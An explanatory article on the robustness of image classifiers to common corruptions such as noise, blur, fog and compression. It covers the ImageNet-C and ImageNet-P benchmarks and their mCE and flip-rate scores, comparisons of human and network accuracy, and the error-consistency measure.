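# Robustness of Image Classifiers to Common Corruptions and Perturbations

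## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust to corruption?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Its corruption robustness is its average accuracy on pictures degraded in ordinary ways, such as by grain from a dark room, blur from a moving hand, fog, or blockiness from heavy compression. A corruption lowers an image's quality without changing what it shows, and nobody designs it to fool a particular model. Classifiers that make very few errors on clean photographs often fail on corrupted ones that people still recognise. Since the late 2010s, researchers have worked to measure, explain and fix this weakness.

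Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (September 2026) report a typical case in *AgroVisNet*. They trained a network to sort phone photographs of radish, potato and pointed gourd into twelve healthy and diseased conditions, and it labelled 99.57% of the test photographs correctly. They then ran the same network on copies of those photographs that they had artificially degraded at five increasing strengths. Accuracy stayed above 95% under JPEG compression and above 90% under blur until the fifth level. With added noise, accuracy was still 97.11% at level two but fell to 67.33% at level three and 20.16% at level five. Brightening the photographs reduced accuracy from the first level, and by the fifth it was 23.85%, compared with about 8% for random guessing among twelve classes. Mandal and colleagues attribute these losses to their controlled lighting, which kept strong sensor noise and large changes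 of exposure out of the training images. That is plausible, but they have not yet retrained the network on noisy and overexposed photographs to check.

### What a test score promises

Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. The plant classifier has 290,572 parameters, and the largest models have billions. A colour picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, so a picture 224 pixels square (a common input size) is 150,528 numbers. The network uses these to compute a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

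During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs a collection of labelled images, the training set, through the network and adjusts the parameters in small steps so that the right labels score higher. Researchers then count the network's mistakes on the test set, a separate collection held back from training. Top-1 error is the share of test images whose highest-scoring label is wrong, and clean error is the top-1 error on unaltered images. Much of the research on corruption uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, whose 50,000 validation images usually serve as the test set.

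Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers respond to edges and textures within a small area and its later layers respond to larger shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and each layer updates its description of each patch using all the others, with learned weights that set how much each one counts. Either design can be pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on the task at hand.

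Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the training images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. A test score may not show its benefit. When Mandal and colleagues trained without augmentation, their accuracy on clean test images rose from 99.04% to 99.20%. They kept it anyway because photographs from real fields will vary in ways that their test set does not.

A test score estimates a classifier's accuracy on new images from the same distribution as the test images, which means the same mixture of subjects, cameras, lighting and picture quality. If a classifier gets 76% of 50,000 test images right, its accuracy on further images from that distribution is within about 0.4 percentage points of 76%, with 95% confidence. This calculation gives no bound for out-of-distribution images, which are unlike the data on which the model was trained. Saenko, in *Is My Dataset Biased?*,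 gives the example of a pedestrian detector that learns from pictures of people on the sidewalk and could then fail on jaywalkers.

Corruption is an unusually simple form of this problem. Fog changes how a bus looks, but the correct label is still "bus". Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and label stays the same. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* that benchmark builders corrupt the original evaluation images themselves. Each corrupted image can therefore be compared with its original, and any difference in error is due to the corruption. Images of jaywalkers have no such originals, so a drop in accuracy could come from the pose, the background or the traffic.

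### Four families of corruption

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) groups common corruptions into four families and introduces ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption types from these families to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each.

| Family | Members and usual causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (light arriving as discrete photons); impulse noise (bit errors) |
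| Blur | Defocus (subject out of focus); frosted glass (textured windows or panels); motion (camera moving quickly); zoom (camera moving rapidly towards the subject) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice crystals on a lens or window); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast (lighting and the object's colour); elastic distortion (small regions stretched or squeezed); pixelation (enlarging a small image); JPEG artefacts (lossy compression) |

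Shot noise would exist even in a perfect camera, because photons reach the sensor at random moments. Two identical exposures of a still scene therefore give slightly different photon counts. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by about the square root of N. That is about 100 photons, or 1% of the signal, for a bright pixel that collects 10,000, and about 10 photons, or 10%, for a dark pixel that collects 100. This is why photographs taken in dim rooms look grainy.

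Motion blur also arises while the camera is collecting light. If the camera shakes while the shutter is open, the sensor adds up slightly shifted pictures. Pixelation arises later, when software enlarges a small picture by copying each pixel's value into many pixels, which produces visible squares.

The grouping is a convention, and other researchers group the corruptions differently. *FDSML* (2026) puts brightness under digital and elastic distortion in a separate geometric family. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) adds rotation, shear, translation and scaling to the geometric family. A "weather" or "digital" average may thus cover different corruptions in different papers.

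Corruptions also differ in how quickly accuracy falls as they become more severe. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) reports accuracy by severity for two vision transformers on a 100-class version of the benchmark. From the mildest to the strongest severity, the accuracy of the model with the better overall average fell from 80.1% to 69.3% under brightness changes, from 76.1% to 18.2% under Gaussian noise, and from 73.3% to 14.6% under contrast changes.

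A corruption is supposed to leave the content of the image intact, but at some severity it no longer does. *SwordBench* (2026) dropped severity 5 of ImageNet-C because it often hides the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find this point by experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They scored the visible damage to each picture from 0 (none) to 1 (total), using a formula that predicts how people judge image quality, and then had about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in degraded pictures. For artificial frost, people tolerated damage up to 0.84 without losing accuracy. They argue that a machine should not lose accuracy within that range either. This seems fairer than expecting perfection at every severity, but it requires new human data for each task and each type of damage.

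### Average case, worst case and stability

Hendrycks and Dietterich turned the idea into a formula. Let f be the classifier, D the distribution that supplies images x with their true labels y, and C a set of corruptions, each a function c that turns a clean image x into a degraded image c(x). Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right].$$

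The inner part is the probability that the classifier gives the true label after corruption c, or in practice its accuracy on a test set with c applied. The outer part averages these accuracies over the corruptions, ideally weighting each by how often it occurs in the world. Wang and colleagues add the condition that the training data contain none of the corruptions in C, so that the score measures generalisation to unfamiliar corruptions.

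An average can hide a disaster. Take two imaginary classifiers and three corruptions with equal weight:

| | Brightness | JPEG | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 97% | 95% | 24% | 72% |
| Classifier B | 71% | 70% | 69% | 70% |

Classifier A has the higher average, yet it is nearly useless on noisy pictures. Whether that matters depends on how much weight noise gets. For a daytime camera with noise in 5% of its corrupted pictures, and the other two corruptions equally common, A scores about 92% and B about 70%. For a night camera with noise in 60% of them, A falls to about 53% while B stays near 70%. Benchmarks have to choose a weighting, and ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruption types equally, which matches no particular camera. The choice of corruption strengths matters in the same way. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative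 to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged evenly over the whole range from no visible damage to total loss, and noted that heavy snow might deserve extra weight for a system used in the Arctic.

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case. Here somebody does tamper with the picture, adding a small change δ calculated to make one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation:

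$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change and b is a small limit on it. Read literally, the formula has the attacker pick a single δ for all images. Attackers normally tailor δ to each image, and Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, write the definition that way: an image counts as a success only if the classifier gives the true label for every permitted δ.

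A worst-case score depends heavily on whether the attacker must use one corruption for all images or can choose one for each image. Suppose the attacker can use the three corruptions against the imaginary classifiers A and B. With one corruption for all images, B's worst score is 69% and A's is 24%. With a separate choice for each image, the score depends on how much a classifier's failures under the three corruptions overlap. B fails on 29%, 30% and 31% of images, so if these failures never overlap, it classifies only 10% of images correctly under all three. A's score cannot fall below 16%, so B could score lower than A even though its performance is steadier.

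Corruptions and attacks also differ in size. The ℓ∞ norm, a standard measure of δ, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Muthukumar and colleagues show a photograph of a rose hip after Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of saturation. Each corruption changes some pixel value by 240 steps out of 255, yet the rose hip is still easy to recognize. A guarantee against tiny changes does not cover changes this large, and a classifier that does well on average under noise and blur may still misclassify an image after a tiny change calculated by an attacker.

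Perturbation robustness concerns small changes that nobody has aimed at the model, such as a shift of the picture by one pixel. With ε for such a change and 𝓔 for the set of them, Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right].$$

This score compares the classifier's answer on the perturbed image with its own answer on the clean image, instead of with the true label y. It therefore measures stability, and a program that answers "toucan" to every image would get a perfect score. But the score needs no labels, which Shen and colleagues note are often missing once a system is in use. Stability and accuracy still constrain each other. If a classifier is right on 76% of clean images and keeps its answer on 90% of perturbed ones, its accuracy on the perturbed images must be between 66% and 86%.

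Researchers disagree about how far average-case and worst-case errors share a cause. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used theory and experiments to argue that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are two manifestations of the same phenomenon, and urged researchers developing adversarial defences to test them on ImageNet-C as well. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) separates the two more sharply, because gains in one kind of robustness do not necessarily carry over to the other. These views are compatible, since errors with the same cause may still need different fixes. Gains do carry over in some cases. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network fine-tuned with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken,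 and found that its predictions changed 41% less often under ordinary small perturbations.

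## How was the weakness found, and how did people compare?

By 2016 researchers knew that an attacker could fool an accurate classifier with a tiny, calculated change to a picture. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, argued that such changes are unlikely in practice, and that poor focus, cheap sensors and compression are much more likely. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten per class, and degraded them in five ways: blur, noise, lower contrast, JPEG compression and JPEG2000 compression. They then tested four convolutional networks, already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on the degraded copies.

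JPEG compression reduced accuracy only at quality settings below about 10 out of 100, and lower contrast had a fairly small effect. Blur and noise did much more damage. Even moderate blur considerably reduced the accuracy of all four networks. Under noise with a standard deviation of 90, on pixel values from 0 to 255, their accuracy averaged less than 20%. Dodge and Karam remark that people can still easily recognise pictures that noisy, but they did not test any people.

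The weakness might have come from the training photographs. Many of ImageNet's pictures come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that people tend to upload the shots that came out well. They tested VGG-16, one of Dodge and Karam's four networks, on validation images with simulated blur. Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of a small disk around it, motion blur averages along a short straight line, and camera shake averages along a random curved path. They then fine-tuned copies of the network on different mixtures of pictures, for only three passes through the training set. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

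| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Sharp | Strong defocus | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.9% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and defocused | 90.6% | 87.0% | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Strong defocus only | 16.1% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |

Fine-tuning VGG-16 on both sharp and defocused pictures recovered most of the accuracy it had lost to strong defocus, with almost no change in accuracy on sharp ones. The blurred pictures therefore still contained enough information for VGG-16 to use once it had trained on examples. Some of the gain carried over between defocus and camera shake, but fine-tuning on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. A network fine-tuned only on strong defocus could no longer handle sharp pictures.

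The recovery was weaker in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. Strong defocus cut mIoU from 70.0% to 23.1%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. Blur smears the boundaries the network has to find, so some of this loss probably comes from missing information.

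Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, tested a commercial image-labeling service rather than a research model. They added impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, which sets randomly chosen pixel values to 0 or 255. They increased the share of altered values from 5% in steps of 5% until the service returned completely different labels. For example, it labeled a teapot with 10% noise "Biology". Across 100 ImageNet pictures, the labels changed completely at 14.25% noise on average, and at 35% or less for every picture.

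Hosseini and colleagues also found a simple fix. When they first passed the noisy pictures through a filter that relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, the service returned mostly the same labels as for the originals. They used a different filter for Gaussian noise, so the fix depends on knowing which kind of noise is present. Their results apply to the service as it was on 7 April 2017. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) describes the service as more robust than it had been a few years earlier, though rotating a picture could still change its labels.

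Each of these studies used its own images, corruption strengths and score, so their results are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich addressed this in 2019 with ImageNet-C.

### People take the same tests

For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds. People could look for as long as they liked and consult example photographs of each breed. They averaged 92.9% on clean pictures, after Dodge and Karam dropped one participant who scored 8%. They then saw each test picture with the strongest blur or noise first, and again at a weaker level after every wrong answer. Dodge and Karam tested three networks with the same procedure.

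People scored far higher than networks trained on clean pictures, and higher than copies of those networks fine-tuned on the distortion used in the test. When the distortion was strong, the networks without fine-tuning classified most of the dogs as one or two breeds. The mistakes of people and networks showed little correlation.

The procedure probably overstates human accuracy somewhat. A correct answer at one level also counts as correct at every weaker level, so someone guessing at random among ten breeds on each viewing would score 10% at the strongest level but 41% by the fifth viewing. A network that repeats the same wrong answer does not benefit from extra tries. Only the strongest level is unaffected, because it allows a single try.

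Later that year Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight people in a laboratory, showing each picture for only 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. The pictures came from eight classes that are easy to tell apart, such as elephant and flamingo, and people got 99.3% of the clean ones right. Networks fine-tuned on distorted pictures came close to people at most distortion strengths, but people did better at the strongest. Long inspection therefore cannot explain the whole human lead. Dodge and Karam note that colour alone may often give the answer with such easy classes, and a harder test might have shown a wider gap.

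Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), with 82,880 human trials in twelve experiments, one for each kind of image change. In each trial, an observer saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of noise for another 200, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair.

The short exposure and the noise patch make the comparison fairer to the networks, which process a picture in a single pass. The brain also sends signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, and a brief picture followed by the noise patch leaves little time for that. The 16 categories are easier for people to use than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog that most people cannot name. To get a network's answer, Geirhos and colleagues added up its probabilities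 for all the ImageNet classes within each category and took the category with the highest total. Adding up favours categories with many classes, such as dog, and in later studies they averaged the probabilities instead.

These controls also limit the conclusions. People might do better with more time, so the human scores do not establish the limit of human vision. A choice among 16 broad categories cannot show whether people or classifiers are better at fine distinctions in a noisy picture. Most experiments had five or six observers, all students, who each completed over a thousand trials. The results are therefore precise for those few people but weak evidence of how much people differ.

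Geirhos and colleagues compared their observers with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures: ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks did about equally well on pictures in greyscale or with reversed colours. People were slightly better at low contrast and clearly better under noise, blur and rotation. As the pictures got worse, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time.

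### Better than people on one noise, near chance on another

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks from scratch on the 16 categories, each on pictures with one kind of distortion. The networks were all ResNet-50s, a widely used convolutional design with 50 layers. Each clearly outscored people on the distortion it had trained on.

The advantage rarely extended to other distortions, as two kinds of noise show most clearly. Uniform noise raises or lowers every pixel by a small random amount within fixed limits. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a human eye, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other.

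Training on more kinds of distortion did not help networks handle a new one either. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both were highly accurate on the eight distortions they were trained on, but reached only 11% to 14% accuracy on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%. Since nobody can train on every possible distortion, Geirhos and colleagues doubted that distorted training pictures alone could solve the problem.

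The networks that did better than people had trained on a huge number of pictures with exactly the test distortion, while the human observers had about ten minutes of practice. The result therefore applies only to people without equivalent training. Geirhos and colleagues had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but they expected people to handle it about as well as uniform noise because the two look alike.

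The near-total failure to transfer may also depend on the set-up. Vasiljevic and colleagues found a fair amount of transfer between defocus and camera shake, but they started from a network already trained on all of ImageNet, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on about a fifth of it. The distortions also differed. Defocus and camera shake both remove fine detail, while uniform noise alters every pixel slightly and salt-and-pepper noise destroys some pixels completely.

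### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two classifiers can both be right on 80% of pictures and fail on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of how far two classifiers, human or machine, fail on the same pictures. They called it error consistency. Let the two have accuracies p₁ and p₂. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share of pictures equal to

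$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

With c_obs for the share on which they really are both right or both wrong, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If two classifiers each miss 20 of 100 pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they would be expected to share 4 mistakes. They would then agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 68 pictures, which gives κ = 0. If they share 8 mistakes, they agree on 76 pictures and κ is 0.25. If they miss the same 20, κ is 1. The measure ignores which wrong label each classifier chose, so if one labels a cat "bottle" and the other labels it "dog", that counts as agreement.

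Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency (κ) using existing data on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. κ was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and people. Convolutional networks of quite different designs had more consistent errors with one another than people did. A low κ is good evidence that two systems work differently, but a high κ does not prove that they work alike, because different methods can produce the same errors.

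The 2018 data did not allow this analysis for noise and blur, because different observers had seen different pictures. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) therefore ran new experiments in which several people saw the same pictures, again with 200-millisecond exposures and 16 categories. They added existing data on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that mix one object's shape with another's texture, for a total of 85,120 trials from 90 observers on 17 test sets. Some test sets contain corruptions such as noise, blur and low contrast, and others contain sketches, silhouettes or rotated pictures. They compared people with 52 models, five of which appear here with scores from the paper's appendix. The five include Noisy Student, which learned partly from pictures that another network had labelled, and OpenAI's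 CLIP, which learned to match web pictures with their accompanying text.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy over the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 1.3 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

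People's average accuracy lies between CLIP's and ViT-L's, so the best models had caught up with people who saw each image only briefly. The largest gains came from bigger training sets. More accurate models did not necessarily make more human-like mistakes, though. Noisy Student was the most accurate of the 52 models, but its error consistency with people was about the same as AlexNet's. In 2025, researchers compared people and models again on LAION-C, a benchmark for models trained on web-scale data.

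Under uniform noise and low contrast, the best models were more accurate than people, but the more accurate models did not make more human-like mistakes. Under blur, people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how closely its mistakes matched theirs. All these scores leave out conditions in which people averaged below 20%, because errors made by guessing reveal little, so they cannot show whether models do better than people on pictures that people can hardly recognise.

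*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) also describes statistical limits of error consistency (κ). When two classifiers are equally accurate, κ equals the probability that one copies the other's answer instead of answering independently. When their accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. In the 2020 data on silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, and at those accuracies κ cannot exceed 0.56 even if their mistakes overlap as much as possible. For two people with similar accuracy, the limit is close to 1, so differences in accuracy alone may explain part of the gap between human-human and human-model agreement.

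Klein and colleagues also resampled the 2021 trials to see how much the scores depend on chance. People still agreed with each other more than with any model. The differences between models were much less certain, because each model's 95% confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The scores of 0.206 for ViT-L and 0.208 for ResNet-50 are therefore effectively the same. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, with accuracy near 75%, but each condition in the 2021 data has between 160 and 640 pictures.

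## How do ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P score a model?

Hendrycks and Dietterich released two fixed tests so that researchers could no longer choose the images and corruption strengths that favored their own methods. ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier is right on degraded images. ImageNet-P measures how often its prediction changes as an image changes slightly.

### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote a program for each of their 15 corruption types and ran it on every ImageNet validation image at five severities, from barely noticeable to devastating. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each image, or 3.75 million images in total. They randomized the corruptions where possible, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files.

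A network could score well by training on the same 75 corruptions, but its score would then be a poor guide to its accuracy under new ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an early version of the same paper, ruled out such training. The 2019 version only discourages it and asks researchers to state whether they did it. Researchers may train on any other pictures, and on other distortions such as uniform noise. This leaves it unclear how to treat Gaussian noise, which is one of the 15 types and also a popular way to alter training pictures. Ford and colleagues, who trained networks on Gaussian noise, left that type out of their overall average.

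Researchers also need something to tune their methods on. For this Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions, one per family:

- speckle noise, which tends to be stronger where the picture is brighter
- Gaussian blur, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives nearer ones more weight
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens
- saturation, which makes colours stronger or weaker

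ImageNet-C also has smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C, with 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet-C, with 64×64-pixel images. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) uses Tiny ImageNet-C with a network that takes small images, because shrinking the ImageNet-C images could change the corruptions themselves. For example, averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise.

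The small-image editions take little compute to run, but Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in 2018 that results on 32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. Wang and colleagues note that the CIFAR edition includes 19 corruptions, the 15 test types plus the four extras. Anyone who tunes a method on the extras and then reports the 19-type average has therefore partly tuned on the test set.

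### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier f gets wrong under corruption type c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates for one corruption type and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the convolutional network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

A model's corruption error for each corruption type is its error divided by AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types, in percent. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and a lower score is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does.

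A classifier can have a low mCE just because it is good at classifying pictures in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second score for how much it loses. The relative corruption error first subtracts each network's clean error at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}.$$

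Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

Here are the error rates, in percent, of an imaginary model on one corruption type. AlexNet's figures are also made up, except its clean error.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum over severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 24 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 | 280 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 380 |

The corruption error is 280/380, or 73.7%. For the relative score, subtracting five times the clean error leaves 280 − 5 × 24 = 160 for the model and 380 − 5 × 43.5 = 162.5 for AlexNet, which gives 160/162.5, or 98.5%. The model makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted pictures, but corruption raises its error rate by almost as many percentage points.

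### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested several convolutional networks trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, and the results were much like this example. The last column, the mean flip rate, comes from ImageNet-P.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
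| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness itself had barely changed, and that newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images. Some designs, including DenseNet and ResNeXt, did have a relative mCE below 100.

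The paper also lists AlexNet's error rate on each corruption type, so the scores can be converted back into plain error rates. AlexNet averages about 79% error on corrupted images, and ResNet-50 about 61%. Compared with clean images, corruption raises ResNet-50's error by about 37 points and AlexNet's by about 35.

Cleaning up the images first gave mixed results. A standard noise-removal filter raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because it removed fine detail from images that had no noise. Evening out local contrast and training for five more epochs lowered it to 74.5. A test on noise alone might well have favoured the noise filter, which is a good reason to test on many types of corruption.

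### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P consists of short sequences of more than 30 frames each, made from the ImageNet validation images. The sequences cover ten kinds of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, sideways shift, rotation, tilt and scaling. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered copy of the previous one. In a shift sequence, for example, the picture slides left one pixel at a time, and every frame remains high quality.

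Take m sequences of n frames, and write $x_{i,j}$ for frame j of sequence i. The flip probability for perturbation p is the share of steps at which the classifier's top label changes:

$$\mathrm{FP}^f_p=\frac{\#\{(i,j):\ j\geq 2,\ f(x_{i,j})\neq f(x_{i,j-1})\}}{m(n-1)}.$$

The flip probability is the fraction of steps between consecutive frames at which the model's predicted label changes. In noise sequences, each frame's noise does not build on the last frame's, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean first one instead. The flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average flip rate over the ten perturbations.

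ResNet-18's predicted label changed between adjacent frames of the scaling sequences 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times over 30 steps. A person would see the same object growing or shrinking a little. AlexNet's predicted label changed 23.5% of the time.

Some products show the user several guesses, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also score the five highest-ranked labels. Their top-5 distance adds up how many places each of these labels moves from one frame to the next, and stops counting once a label leaves the top five. The distance is 1 if the fifth label falls to sixth place, 2 if the first two labels swap, and 12 if the order of all five reverses. They average this distance over all steps and again divide by AlexNet's value.

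Models that were more robust to perturbations were not always more robust to corruptions. VGG-19 had a lower flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a higher mCE. The two stability scores, flip rate and top-5 distance, can also move in opposite directions. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, improved VGG-19's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 and slightly improved its mean flip rate from 66.9 to 65.1, but worsened its top-5 distance from 78.6 to 80.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalisation made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations, which is true only of the top-5 distance.

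Flip probability ignores the true label, so it can also be low when a classifier gives a long run of wrong answers. Suppose a classifier gets the first 15 frames of a sequence right, then switches to a wrong label and keeps it to the end. It flips once in 30 steps, a rate of 3.3%, but is wrong on about half the frames. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* uses labels to score robustness to tiny changes. Its score is the rise in error under noise too faint to see, divided by the error on clean images. A classifier whose error rises from 5% to 6% would score 20%.

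### What dividing by AlexNet does

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even an imaginary network that is always wrong, which would make mCE the plain average of the error rates. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) defends dividing by AlexNet's error because this gives each corruption type a roughly similar share of the total. Both points are fair, but the choice of baseline can still change which of two models scores better.

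AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a model's brightness error by one percentage point therefore lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much as cutting its impulse noise error by one point. For example, a method that cuts a network's impulse noise error by 10 points lowers its average error across corruptions more than a method that cuts its brightness error by 7 points, but lowers its mCE less.

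The effect is larger in relative mCE, which divides by AlexNet's rise in error. That rise is only 13 points for brightness changes but almost 49 for impulse noise. AlexNet's error also rises fairly little under JPEG compression and elastic distortion, by 17 and 21 points. ResNet-50's error rises by about 23 and 31 points, so its relative corruption errors on these two types are 132 and 146. Without them, its relative mCE would be 99.8 instead of 105. The finding that ResNet-50 is slightly *less* robust than AlexNet thus depends on these two corruption types, though the broader finding that the two models are close in robustness does not.

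Another weakness of relative mCE is that it can penalize a network for being more accurate on clean images. If fog were so thick that AlexNet and ResNet-50 could only guess among the 1,000 classes, both would reach 99.9% error. AlexNet's error would have risen by 56.4 points and ResNet-50's by 76.0, so ResNet-50 would get a relative corruption error of 135% even though both networks had the same error in the fog.

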